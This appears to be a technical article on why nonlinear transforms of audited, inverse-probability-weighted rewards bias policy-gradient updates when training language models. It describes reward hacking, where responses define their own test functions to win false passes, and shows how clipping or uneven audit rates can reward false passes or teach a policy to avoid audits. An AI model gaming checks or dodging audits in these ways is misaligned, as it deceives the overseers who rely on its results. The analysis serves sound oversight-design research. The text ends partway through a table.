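# Why nonlinear transforms of an unbiased reward estimate bias the policy update

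## Audited rewards and the update they are meant to produce

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by sampling outputs from it, giving each output a number called a reward, and adjusting the model's parameters so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. A trustworthy reward often takes a lot of work to obtain. A computer can run a few unit tests on a piece of code in seconds, but an experienced programmer may need an hour to find out whether the code does what the user wanted.

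Most training therefore relies on the check that is easier to run, and a policy can learn to exploit it. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a programming environment in which a response can define its own test function, which the grader runs in place of a real test. If the program in such a response would fail the real tests, the response is a false pass, meaning that the easier check accepts it but a proper check would reject it.

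Instead of checking every output, an expert can audit a random few. An audit reveals an output's true reward, r, and each output has a known probability, p, of being audited. If the trainer records r/p for each audited output and zero for the rest, the recorded rewards are correct on average. But training code usually transforms rewards before using them. It may cap large values or divide by a standard deviation. The transformed estimate is only guaranteed to match the transformed true reward on average if the transform multiplies the reward by a fixed number and adds a constant.

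### Dividing by the audit probability

Let Z equal 1 if the expert audits a particular output and 0 if not. The scaled audited reward is Zr/p. Its average over the audit lottery takes one line:

E[Zr/p] = p · (r/p) + (1 − p) · 0 = r.

An estimate is unbiased when its average equals its target, which here is the true reward of the individual output being scored. The argument requires no assumption about how rewards vary across outputs. With p = 0.05, each audited output represents twenty outputs.

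The price is noise. The square of Zr/p equals r²/p² with probability p and zero otherwise, so its mean is r²/p, and subtracting the squared mean gives

Var(Zr/p) = r²/p − r² = r²(1 − p)/p.

For an output worth 1 and p = 0.05, the variance is 19, so the standard deviation is about 4.4 around a true value of 1. An output worth 0 has no audit noise.

Survey statisticians have used this device for decades. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, estimated the total of a quantity over a population whose units had different chances of entering the sample. Their estimator divides each sampled value by its unit's chance of inclusion and adds up the results. According to the survey-sampling text *Unequal probability sampling*, the reciprocal of that chance is called the design weight, and for a simple random sample of fixed size the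 formula reduces to the sample mean times the population size. Independent audits differ slightly from that case because the number of audits varies from batch to batch. The estimator still divides by the expected number of audits, np for n outputs, rather than the actual number.

Since the variance grows with r², it depends on where the reward scale puts its zero. The correction form takes advantage of this. Suppose a cheap reward f is available for every output. The trainer uses

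f + Z(r − f)/p,

that is, the cheap reward everywhere plus, on audited outputs, the scaled difference between true and cheap reward. The mean is f + (r − f) = r, however bad the cheap reward is. The variance becomes (r − f)²(1 − p)/p, so audit noise appears only where the cheap reward is wrong. Setting f to zero gives back the scaled audited reward.

Suppose a check awards 1 for a pass, and the audit probability is p = 0.05. A genuine pass gets 1 whether or not it is audited. A false pass gets 1 if it escapes audit and 1 − 1/0.05 = −19 if it is audited, so its average reward is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0, which is the correct value. The reward of −19 is far outside the original scale, and training code often clips such values.

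*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses the same formula outside training. It estimates the quality of each competing option by adding the mean proxy score to the mean difference between audited and proxy scores, with each difference weighted by the reciprocal of its audit probability. Li and colleagues include a version in their training experiments. In their arithmetic-puzzle environment, a pass on the proxy check earns 1.2, the target for a false pass is −0.8, and the audit probability p is 0.28, so a caught false pass receives 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28, or about −5.94. This estimate is unbiased for the reward that a full audit would assign with the −0.8 penalty, so changing the penalty changes the target.

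### From rewards to a policy gradient

A reward changes the policy through the score. The score s of an output is the gradient of the output's log-probability under the policy with respect to the policy's parameters. It points in the direction that makes the output more likely. A language model writes an output token by token, so the output's score is the sum of the tokens' scores.

What training should follow is the policy gradient, the gradient of expected true reward. Write J for the expected reward, π(y) for the probability of output y, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters. For a single prompt,

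J = Σ π(y) r(y), and so ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y).

The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), which rearranges to ∇π(y) = π(y) s(y). Substituting,

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) s(y) = E[r s].

The policy gradient is the average of reward times score over outputs sampled from the policy. Averaging over prompts as well doesn't change the argument. The derivation assumes that training changes how often the policy produces a given output but not that output's true reward.

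With audits, the trainer replaces each r by Zr/p and computes, for n sampled outputs,

(1/n) Σ (Zᵢ rᵢ/p) sᵢ.

This number depends on two random steps. The policy samples the outputs in the batch, and the audit lottery then picks which of them the expert sees. With the batch held fixed, every rᵢ and sᵢ is a constant, and averaging over the lottery alone gives (1/n) Σ rᵢ sᵢ. This is the full-audit update, which the same training procedure would make if the expert audited every output. Averaging the full-audit update over the policy's sampling gives ∇J.

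In this simple procedure, the two targets agree on average. They can differ in procedures that process the rewards further, because the resulting update may not match the policy gradient even when every output is audited. Calling an update "unbiased" is then ambiguous unless the target is specified.

The averaging over the lottery requires that, given everything the trainer can see about an output, its chance of an audit does not depend on its unseen true reward. This condition is easy to break in practice. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) states a careful version for human audits of AI agents: the evaluator fixes the audit rule before auditing begins, the rule uses only what is visible beforehand, and the draws are independent of the labels and of each other. The audit probability may differ between outputs, so an evaluator can audit suspicious-looking ones more often, provided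 that the evaluator divides each result by that output's audit probability.

Li and colleagues prove that auditing whole groups of outputs together gives the same expected gradient as auditing single outputs, if each output keeps the same chance of an audit and the trainer does nothing to the rewards beyond subtracting their group's mean. Under these conditions, the audits don't need to be independent, and coupling them changes only the noise in the gradient.

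The calculation above no longer holds for the correction form if the proxy reward f is a model trained on the audit label of the output it is scoring, because f then depends on Z. In the extreme case, the model memorizes every audited label, so r − f is zero on every audited output and the correction disappears. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* avoids this by splitting the data into parts and predicting each part with a model fitted on the others. Results from earlier batches don't cause this problem. They have shaped the current policy, but the calculation takes that policy as given.

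### A policy with two choices

For example, suppose a policy chooses between A and B with probability 1/2 each. A is a safe partial answer, always worth 0.3. B is an attempt at the full answer, worth 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so it is the better choice, with an average worth of 0.5. Whether an attempt at B succeeds is settled before any audit, so that randomness is part of the sampling, not the lottery.

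The policy has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each choice, and each choice's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. For B's logit, the score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 when the policy picks B and −0.5 when it picks A. The true gradient of expected reward with respect to B's logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.05, the product of the two probabilities and the difference in average worth. This gradient is positive, so training should raise B's logit.

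Now let p = 0.05. An audited A has a scaled reward of 0.3/0.05 = 6, and an audited B has 20 or 0.

| Outcome | Probability | Scaled audited reward | Score | Contribution to the mean update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, audited | 0.025 | 6 | −0.5 | −0.075 |
| B worth 1, audited | 0.0125 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| B worth 0, audited | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| No audit | 0.95 | 0 | ±0.5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.05, which is the true gradient. Without the row for the rare reward of 20, the expected update would be −0.075 and would push the policy toward A. A clipping limit that shrinks the 20 without removing it can also push the policy toward A.

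The estimate is noisy, as the variance formula suggests. The update from a single output has a standard deviation of about 1.21, some 24 times its mean. If every output were audited, the standard deviation would be about 0.27. To reduce the standard error of the average update to the size of the gradient, the trainer needs roughly 590 outputs at p = 0.05, compared with 29 under full auditing. But 590 outputs at that rate require only about 29 audits, so the expert does nearly the same amount of work either way. The sparse design does require more generated outputs, but these are usually cheaper than audits.

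The example also shows what happens when the chance of an audit depends on the outcome. Suppose the expert unintentionally audits 8% of successful Bs and 2% of failed ones. The overall audit rate for B is still 5%, so it doesn't reveal the imbalance, and the trainer keeps dividing by 0.05. The successful Bs now contribute 0.25 × 0.08 × 20 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the expected update is 0.125, two and a half times the true gradient.

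### Inverse weighting in a training method

Estimators of this kind are already used to train language models. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automated check supplies the reward. It estimates the direction in which the parameters should move to make false passes rarer. The method audits each output the check accepted with a known probability. An audited false pass contributes its score divided by that probability. All other outputs contribute zero, and the sum is divided by the number of generated outputs, audited or not.

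The proof uses the same two-stage average as before. For an accepted output, dividing by the audit probability cancels the chance of an audit. Averaging the result over the policy's outputs gives the gradient of the probability of a false pass. Rejected outputs need no audits, since they cannot be false passes. The guarantee does not cover accepted outputs that have no chance of being audited, or audits whose labels are systematically wrong.

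In their language-model experiment, Moya and colleagues audit each accepted response with probability 1, 0.5 or 0.25, so an audited false pass counts four times at the lowest rate. They subtract from each response's value the average value of the other responses to the same prompt. This does not change the mean of the gradient estimate, because the average does not depend on the response itself and the score has mean zero.

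The paper's main method first removes the part of the estimate that lies along the estimated gradient of the cheap reward. With the batch held fixed, this operation is still linear in the audit results, because the cheap-reward gradient does not use them. The code then divides the correction by its length and rescales it to match the optimizer's step. That length depends on which responses the lottery picked, so the proof of unbiasedness covers the gradient estimate but not the parameter change made from it.

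## Which operations keep an estimate unbiased

Training code may add, multiply, cap or average audited rewards, or divide one by another. Some of these operations keep the average correct for any rewards and any audit probability, while others do so only in special cases.

### Sums and fixed multiples

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and multiplying a random quantity by a fixed number multiplies its average by that number. For random X and Y and fixed a and b,

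E[X + Y] = E[X] + E[Y] and E[a + bX] = a + b E[X].

The rule for sums holds even if X and Y are dependent. A function of the form f(x) = a + bx is called affine, or loosely linear. For any affine f, the second rule gives E[f(X)] = f(E[X]), so E[f(Zr/p)] = f(r) for a scaled audited reward.

Once the policy has generated a batch, the outputs' scores and lengths are fixed, meaning that the audit lottery cannot change them. The code can multiply each reward by its output's score, weight it by the output's length, subtract the group's mean reward and add up the results. These steps are all linear in the rewards, so the update averaged over the lottery equals the full-audit update. This is the whole proof of Li and colleagues' earlier result on auditing outputs in groups. They note that the proof does not cover division by a group's standard deviation, or the parameter change if the code clips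 the gradient or uses an adaptive optimizer, which sets each parameter's step size from its past gradients.

Replacing each reward r with a + br only multiplies the expected policy gradient by b. The constant a contributes a · E[s], where s(y) = ∇ log π(y) is the score. This term is zero because the probabilities of all outputs sum to 1, so E[s] = Σ π(y) s(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

### Why only affine functions are always safe

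Suppose that a function f satisfies E[f(X)] = f(E[X]) for every random X. Pick any two numbers u and v, and let X equal v with probability t and u with probability 1 − t. The mean of X is (1 − t)u + tv, so the assumption becomes

f((1 − t)u + tv) = (1 − t) f(u) + t f(v).

As t goes from 0 to 1, the left side follows the graph of f from u to v, and the right side follows the straight line between the two endpoints, so the graph is straight between u and v. Since this is true for every pair of numbers, the whole graph is a straight line. The proof does not assume that f is smooth or even continuous.

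An audit produces a two-valued variable of this kind, with the values 0 and r/p. The theorem rules out nonlinear functions that keep the estimate unbiased for every X, but a nonlinear function can still do so for a particular X, depending on the values X takes. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the expert audits half of the outputs, no scaled reward exceeds 2, so a cap of 5 never changes the estimate.

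It is also possible to work out which functions are safe for scaled audited rewards at every r and p. The requirement is

p f(r/p) + (1 − p) f(0) = f(r),

which rearranges to f(r/p) − f(0) = (f(r) − f(0))/p. If the input moves 1/p times as far from zero, the change in f must also be 1/p times as large. So f must be straight on each side of zero, but it may bend at zero itself. The exception exists only because an unaudited output always gets exactly zero.

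### The sign and size of the error

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph, and concave if the line never rises above it. Jensen's inequality states that E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]) for convex f, and the reverse for concave f. For the two-valued X above, E[f(X)] lies on the straight line, and f(E[X]) lies on the graph directly below or above it. Liao and Berg (2017), in *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality*, note that the two sides differ unless X has zero variance or f is linear, though f only needs to be linear over the range of values that X takes.

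For an output worth 1 and p = 0.05, the scaled reward is 20 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Squaring is convex, and the average square is 0.05 × 400 = 20, while the true reward squared is 1. The square root is concave, and its average is about 0.22, while the square root of the true reward is 1. Capping the scaled reward at 5 is also concave, and lowers the average to 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. If the code limits rewards both from above and from below, the function is neither convex nor concave, and Jensen's inequality doesn't determine whether the bias is positive or negative.

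The inequality also does not determine the direction of the update. An upper limit never raises an output's average reward, but the update depends on differences in reward between outputs, and the limit can lower some rewards much more than others.

*Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian* (2026) defines the Jensen gap as the difference E[f(X)] − f(E[X]). A common estimate of its size comes from a Taylor expansion around the mean μ:

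f(X) ≈ f(μ) + f′(μ)(X − μ) + ½ f″(μ)(X − μ)².

The middle term averages to zero, which leaves

E[f(X)] − f(μ) ≈ ½ f″(μ) Var(X).

The error is about half the second derivative f″ at the mean, times the variance. For a scaled audited reward, the variance is r²(1 − p)/p, so the estimated error grows roughly in proportion to 1/p as audits become rarer. For squaring, f″ = 2 and the formula is exact, so the error equals the variance, which is 19 for the output above.

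For most other functions, the expansion becomes inaccurate when p is small. It approximates f near the mean, but the two outcomes are 0 and r/p, and with p = 0.05 and r = 1 the upper one is 19 above the mean. If a trainer compresses large rewards with f(x) = log(1 + x), the curvature at 1 is −1/4, so the formula gives an error of −½ × ¼ × 19 ≈ −2.4. The correct value is log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the predicted average is about −1.7, which is impossible because log(1 + x) is never negative for x ≥ 0. The actual average is 0.05 × log 21 ≈ 0.15, and the error is about −0.54.

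The approximation can also miss a bias entirely. A limit of 5 has no curvature at 1, so the formula gives a bias of zero, even though the limit removes three quarters of the average reward.

Liao and Berg's proof gives an exact expression for the Jensen gap, which is the average height of f above its tangent at the mean, measured at the values that X takes. The gap therefore depends on the shape of f at those values, not on its curvature at the mean. For the logarithm, the graph is 0.19 below the tangent at 0 and 7.15 below it at 20, so the gap is −(0.95 × 0.19 + 0.05 × 7.15) ≈ −0.54. For the limit of 5, the tangent at 1 is the line y = x. The graph meets this line at 0 and is 15 below it at 20, so the gap is −0.05 × 15 = −0.75.

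This also corrects the claim that the error grows like 1/p. As p approaches zero, nearly every output goes unaudited and receives f(0). If f levels off or grows more slowly than a straight line, the rare large rewards don't offset this, so the average tends to f(0) and the error approaches f(0) − f(r). The trainer therefore eventually loses the whole signal with a cap or a logarithm. With a square, the error grows without limit.

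The approximation is useful when all likely outcomes are close to the mean. An average over many audits meets this condition, and so does the correction form when the proxy reward f is close enough to the audited reward r that (r − f)/p is small. A single scaled audited reward doesn't meet it even at high audit rates, because an unaudited output still gets an estimate of zero. At p = 0.9, the formula gives an error of −0.014 for the logarithm, while the true error is −0.021.

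### Bias against the full-audit update and against the policy gradient

The total error of an update, measured against the policy gradient, is the sum of two parts:

mean update − policy gradient = (mean update − mean full-audit update) + (mean full-audit update − policy gradient).

The first bracket is the error from auditing only a fraction of outputs. The second is the error the training procedure would make anyway. The two errors can add up or partly cancel.

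With rewards between 0 and 1, a limit of 5 puts the entire error in the first bracket. The limit never applies when every output is audited, so a test of the code under full auditing would not reveal the error. At p = 0.05, the limit reduces the estimate for an audited success from 20 to 5, which changes the expected update even though the limit and the true rewards are the same as before.

*PAIR* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) proves unbiasedness for both targets separately. Its method saves computation rather than audits. It generates the opening of each response, then finishes a random selection of them, with probabilities that depend on the openings. Averaging over this selection gives the update that the trainer would have made by finishing every response. Averaging again over the policy's sampling gives the policy gradient. Only this second result requires the responses to be independent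 and to come from the current policy. The appendix lists practical changes that invalidate the exact result. These include capping the weights, as well as standardizing rewards and self-normalizing the weights, both of which divide by a random quantity.

The full-audit update is usually a more informative target than the policy gradient for judging an audit scheme. If the two differ, more audits will not remove the difference, and a trainer may have chosen it deliberately, for example by limiting extreme rewards that really occur.

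### Averaging before or after the transform

Suppose a batch contains n outputs, each worth 1, and the code squares or limits their scaled rewards either before or after averaging them. With p = 0.05, the two orders give the expected results below. The correct answer is always 1.

| Outputs | Expected audits | Average, then square | Square, then average | Average, then limit to 5 | Limit to 5, then average |
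|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.95 | 20 | 0.9996 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.095 | 20 | 1.0000 | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 1.0095 | 20 | 1.0000 | 0.25 |

Averaging first reduces the variance before the nonlinear step. With n audits, the variance of the average is 19/n, so the mean of its square is 1 + 19/n, and the bias is inversely proportional to n. If the code transforms first, every term in the average has the same bias, so a larger batch makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce its bias.

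Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, analyse the general case, where a function f transforms an inner average over M samples and an outer average combines N such results. For functions with a bounded slope, they prove that the mean squared error falls at least as fast as 1/N + 1/M. If f is also continuously differentiable, with bounded curvature, the rate improves to 1/N + 1/M². In both cases the error generally stays above zero for a fixed M, however large N becomes. The exception is a linear f, for which one inner sample is enough because the two averages merge into one.

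When training code transforms each output's reward separately, M is 1 because each output has only one reward draw. Generating more outputs increases only N, so a larger batch doesn't remove the bias from limiting individual rewards.

The trainer can't average the rewards first, because averaging discards which output earned which reward. It can instead multiply each reward by its output's score, average the products, and clip the resulting gradient to a maximum length. Clipping is nonlinear, so the clipped gradient has some bias relative to the full-audit update, but the bias shrinks as the batch includes more audits. With few audits the bias can be large, because a single scaled reward may push the gradient over the limit.

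### Products

The average of a product is

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

so multiplying two unbiased estimates gives an unbiased estimate of the product only if they are uncorrelated. A scaled audited reward multiplied by itself fails this test, and its covariance with itself is the variance of 19 found above.

Whether the product of two different outputs' scaled rewards is unbiased depends on how the expert chooses audits. Suppose both outputs are worth 1 and p = 0.05. If the expert audits them independently, both are in the sample with probability 0.0025, and the product of their scaled rewards is then 400. The average is 1, which is correct. If the expert always audits the two together, the product is 400 with probability 0.05, and the average is 20. Auditing whole groups therefore leaves a linear update unbiased but biases a calculation that multiplies rewards from the same group. Dividing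 the product of the true rewards by the probability of auditing both outputs, here 0.05, rather than by p² removes this bias.

Nomand and colleagues need such joint probabilities because their update compares pairs of responses. Each pair contributes ½(rᵢ − rⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ), which the trainer can calculate only after finishing both responses. In a test on a fixed set of responses, they averaged the update over 50,000 random selections. Without weights, the bias was 0.0227. Weights based only on each response's own probability reduced it to 0.0094, and weights based on the joint probability reduced it to 0.0019. With audits, the trainer already has every output's score and lacks only some of the rewards, so the pair formula is linear in the scaled rewards and individual audit probabilities are enough.

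Multiplying the reward estimate by the score introduces no bias, because the randomness in the reward estimate cannot change the score. Reward and score do covary across the policy's samples, but the trainer wants that covariance. It is the policy gradient itself, since the average score is zero and therefore E[rs] = Cov(r, s). *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) starts from this interpretation.

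### Replacing negative values with zero

A trainer who wants to learn only from successes might apply max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This function is not linear, but applying it to the scaled audited reward Zr/p still gives the correct mean, max(0, r). If r is positive, both possible values of Zr/p are at least zero, so the function changes nothing. If r is negative, neither value is above zero, so the result is always zero. This works because the function bends only at zero, and a bend anywhere else can bias the estimate.

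Subtracting a baseline puts some outcomes above the function's bend and others below it. In the earlier example of a policy with two choices, the average reward is 0.4. Choice A is worth 0.3, so its true advantage is −0.1 and the function should give it zero. An audited A has an estimated advantage of 6 − 0.4 = 5.6, which the function leaves unchanged. An unaudited A has an estimated advantage of −0.4, which the function sets to zero. A therefore gets 0.05 × 5.6 = 0.28 on average, even though it is worse than the average output. A successful B should get 0.6 but gets 0.05 × 19.6 = 0.98 on average.

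The correction form fails even without a baseline. The false pass receives −19 when the expert catches it. Replacing that −19 with zero raises its average reward from 0 to 0.95, so the false pass keeps nearly all the reward that the audit should have cancelled.

### Subtracting the group mean

Trainers often sample K outputs for the same prompt and subtract a baseline from each reward to reduce noise. Subtracting the mean reward of the other K − 1 outputs, as Moya and colleagues do, leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls the result the "leave-one-out" estimator.

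The mean of the whole group is not independent of the output, because it includes the output's own reward. Write r̄ for the group mean and r̄₋ᵢ for the mean of the other rewards. Then r̄ = rᵢ/K + r̄₋ᵢ(K − 1)/K, and so

rᵢ − r̄ = ((K − 1)/K) (rᵢ − r̄₋ᵢ).

Every centred advantage is (K − 1)/K times its leave-one-out counterpart, so the expected gradient is scaled by the same factor. In the two-choice example, this reduces the gradient from 0.05 to about 0.044 with K = 8 and to 0.025 with K = 2. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to generating GPU programs, derives the same factor for groups of outputs at a given turn of a conversation.

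Subtracting the group mean is linear in the rewards, so it follows the rule about linear operations and adds no bias relative to the full-audit update. Averaged over the audit lottery, each centred audited reward equals the centred true reward, whatever p is. Subtracting the mean does, however, bias the update relative to the policy gradient. Because rᵢ and sᵢ both depend on the same output, subtracting rᵢ/K from the reward removes 1/K of the gradient when averaged over the policy's sampling. This shrinkage would occur even if every output were audited.

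Since the factor is the same for all outputs, Han and Hu treat it as part of the learning rate. This works if every prompt has the same number of outputs. If some prompts have 2 outputs and others have 16, their gradients shrink to 1/2 and 15/16 of their proper size, and the sum over prompts can point in a different direction.

Han and Hu also identify a case in which the baseline can change the expected update. When the outputs come from a slightly different policy, such as an older version, trainers multiply each score by the ratio of the output's new probability to its old one. The weighted scores still average to zero if the code doesn't clip the ratios. If it does, they generally don't, so adding a constant to every reward can change the expected update.

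The (K − 1)/K result assumes that each output's reward depends on that output alone. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that break this assumption, such as a bonus for differing from the other outputs. With two outputs, both receive the same bonus, so subtracting the group mean cancels it. With larger groups, the update retains (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of the pairwise bonus, which is 1/3 when K = 4 and 3/7 when K = 8. Because the rest of the reward shrinks by a different proportion, the expected update changes direction.

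Gao and colleagues tested this by rewarding a 9-billion-parameter model for matching the distribution of human answers to opinion questions. With two samples per question and the group mean as baseline, the model converged on the majority answer, and its squared error relative to the human distribution rose from 0.20 to 0.49. An estimator that credits each output with its effect on the whole group's reward lowered the error to 0.08. Auditing these rewards at random with probability p and scaling them by 1/p would reproduce either update on average, including the group-mean update that increased the error.

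## Clipping and other changes made to one reward at a time

Training code often changes each reward separately before computing the update. It may cap the reward, take its logarithm or pass it through a function that flattens at large values. One formula gives the exact bias for every change of this kind.

### The effective reward

Suppose the code applies a function f to each scaled audited reward. An output with true reward r gets f(r/p) if the expert audits it and f(0) if not. Averaged over the lottery, it gets

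r̃ = p f(r/p) + (1 − p) f(0).

This average, r̃, is the output's effective reward. The lottery cannot change the output's score s, so the expected update is

E[f(Zr/p) s] = E[r̃ s] = ∇E[r̃].

The last step repeats the derivation of the policy gradient with the effective reward r̃ in place of r. Both f and the audit rule must stay fixed while the gradient is taken. If the trainer adjusts p during training, the formula holds at each step with the current p. The expected update is therefore the exact gradient of expected r̃ instead of expected r.

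### Clipping

If the code caps scaled rewards at L, an output with r ≥ 0 has the effective reward

p · min(r/p, L) = min(r, pL).

Capping the scaled reward at L has the same average effect as capping the true reward at pL. With p = 0.05 and L = 5, the cap on the true reward is 0.25.

In the two-choice example, the cap reduces A from 0.3 to 0.25. It also reduces a successful B from 1 to 0.25, so B's average falls from 0.5 to 0.125. The expected update on B's logit is then

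0.5 × 0.5 × (0.125 − 0.25) = −0.03125.

Without the cap, it was +0.05. The effective rewards don't depend on how often the policy picks B, so the expected update stays negative as training continues, and the policy moves toward always choosing A.

The clipped update lowers B's logit more reliably in larger batches. With 200 outputs, it still raises the logit in about 13% of batches, because the lottery happens to pick more successful Bs than As. With 2,000 outputs, it raises the logit in about 0.2% of batches.

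The cap has to be above 12 for the expected update to favour B, and at least 20 to leave it unbiased. Raising the cap from 5 to 6 makes the update worse, at −0.0375, because A recovers its full 0.3 while B only rises to 0.15. With a cap of 5, the update has the wrong sign whenever p is below 0.12, so a trainer who halves the audit rate from 0.2 to 0.1 to save money would reverse the update without changing the reward code.

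The expected update depends slightly on whether the code caps the rewards before or after subtracting the baseline. If it caps them first and then subtracts a fixed baseline, the expected update is still −0.03125. If it subtracts a baseline of 0.4 first, an audited A and an audited successful B both get 5 after the cap, but every unaudited output gets −0.4, so the expected update is about −0.034.

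Clipping rewards, usually to between −1 and 1, became common in training agents to play Atari video games, whose scores differ enormously in size. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) reports that typical gradient sizes across games span more than six orders of magnitude without clipping and almost four with it. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) uses bowling to illustrate a drawback of clipping. If the reward is the number of pins hit, an agent with clipped rewards gets 1 whether it hits one pin or all ten, so it has no reason to aim for a strike.

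*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) points out that when every nonzero reward is larger than the cap, the agent maximizes how often it gets a reward rather than the total. In the two-choice example, the policy therefore favors A, which earns a reward every time, over B, which earns one only half the time. Maximizing frequency isn't always harmful. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that collecting many rewards of any size suits the design of many Atari games, and clipping gave the highest mean score in one of its comparisons. With audits, the cap on the true reward is pL, so a value of L that suits the task at one audit rate may not suit it at another.

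*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* instead rescales the rewards with Pop-Art, which subtracts a running mean and divides by a running standard deviation. This reduced the range of gradient sizes to less than two orders of magnitude. If the running statistics come only from earlier batches, the rescaling is affine in the current rewards, so it adds no bias from the lottery.

### When clipping only changes the scale

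If true rewards are always 0 or 1 and every output has the same audit probability, the effective reward is

r̃ = f(0) + r · p[f(1/p) − f(0)],

which is affine in r. Any f with f(1/p) > f(0) then leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged. If A were worth 0 instead of 0.3, the cap of 5 would only shrink the update to a quarter of its size, and a higher learning rate could compensate. The reversal in the example depends on partial credit.

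Even with partial credit, if f is increasing and the audit probability is fixed, an output with a higher true reward never has a lower effective reward. The cap made the rewards of A and a successful B equal. The policy favoured A because it can't produce only the successful Bs, so training compares A with the average over B's successes and failures.

### Clipping the correction form

The correction form has no such protection. Write c for the cheap reward, since f now stands for the function. The code computes c + Z(r − c)/p and then applies f, so the effective reward is

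r̃ = p f(c + (r − c)/p) + (1 − p) f(c).

In the earlier false-pass example, c = 1, r = 0 and p = 0.05, so a caught false pass gets −19. If the code raises every reward below −5 to −5, the average goes from 0 to

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−5) = 0.70.

An honest partial answer that both the cheap check and the expert score at 0.5 has a correction of zero, so it gets 0.5 whether or not the expert audits it. Clipping gives the false pass a higher effective reward (0.70), even though its true reward is lower (0). If a policy chooses between the two with equal probability, the expected update on the honest answer's logit should be 0.25 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.125, but with clipping it is 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.70) = −0.05.

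The lower limit must be below −9 for the honest answer to have the higher effective reward. Rarer audits make the problem worse. With p = 0.01, a caught false pass should receive −99, but a limit of −5 gives false passes an effective reward of 0.94. With p of 1/6 or more, the same limit never applies.

The cheap check can also reject a correct answer, so that c = 0 and r = 1. An audit then gives the answer a reward of 20, and a cap of 5 reduces its effective reward from 1 to 0.25. Clipping on both sides moves each of these effective rewards toward the cheap reward.

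Some code might instead clip only the correction, Z(r − c)/p, to [−M, M] and then add c. The effective reward is then c + clip(r − c, −pM, pM). With p = 0.05 and M = 5, audits can change an output's average reward by at most 0.25, so the false pass still receives an average reward of 0.75.

### Clipping the probability ratio

Clipping has another meaning in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training method, where it applies to a ratio of probabilities rather than to rewards. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) defines an objective that limits the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2.

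At the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, so the limits have no effect. In Li and colleagues' experiments on programming problems, the trainer makes one update per batch, so ratio clipping doesn't bias the update. In their arithmetic-puzzle experiments, it makes two updates per batch, and the limits can apply at the second.

Once the ratio ρ has moved away from 1, the bias depends on the sign of the reward. PPO's objective is a · min(ρ, 1 + ε) for a positive reward or advantage a, and a · max(ρ, 1 − ε) for a negative one. For a fixed ratio, the objective is linear in a on each side of zero, with a bend at zero. Functions of this shape add no bias to scaled audited rewards, so PPO adds none either if the code subtracts no baseline.

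The correction form can put a false pass on either side of the bend, at 1 or at −19. Treat the whole output as one action and let ε = 0.2. Under full auditing, its reward is 0 and it contributes nothing to the update. Under sparse auditing, the contribution depends on the ratio:

- At ρ = 1.3, the limit removes the gradient from the positive reward but not from the negative one. The expected contribution is 0.05 × (−19) × 1.3 = −1.235 times the score, which makes the output less likely.
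- At ρ = 0.7, the limit removes the gradient from the negative reward instead. The expected contribution is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 times the score, which makes the output more likely.

In both cases, the bias pushes the output's probability back toward its old value, so it slows the policy's change in either direction. Reward clipping, by contrast, consistently favours the false pass.

### Powers, logarithms and bounded functions

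The formula applies equally to smoother functions. For a power f(x) = xᵃ with a > 0 and r ≥ 0, it gives

r̃ = p (r/p)ᵃ = p¹⁻ᵃ rᵃ.

Under full auditing, the output would receive rᵃ. If p is the same for every output, sparse auditing only multiplies the expected reward by the constant p¹⁻ᵃ, so the expected update has the same direction as under full auditing. That direction may still differ from the policy gradient's, because the update uses rᵃ instead of r.

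Powers are essentially the only functions with this property. Suppose that f(0) = 0, that f is continuous and not zero everywhere, and that scaling its input by any factor k multiplies its output by a constant g(k), so that f(kx) = g(k) f(x). Setting x = 1 gives g(k) = f(k)/f(1), so f(kx) f(1) = f(k) f(x). The only continuous functions that satisfy this on the positive numbers are multiples of powers.

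If p varies between outputs, raising the estimate to a power can also change the direction of the update. Suppose two outputs are both worth 1, so the true rewards favor neither, but the expert audits the more suspicious-looking one with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.05. With a square root, their effective rewards are 0.45 and 0.22, so the policy learns to produce outputs that are more likely to be audited. With a square, they are 5 and 20, so it learns to avoid audits.

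The table gives the results for the two-choice example. The last two columns show the expected update to B's logit when the expert audits every output and when the expert audits 5% of them.

| Function of the scaled reward x | Effective reward of A | Effective reward of B | Update, full audit | Update, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (unchanged) | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
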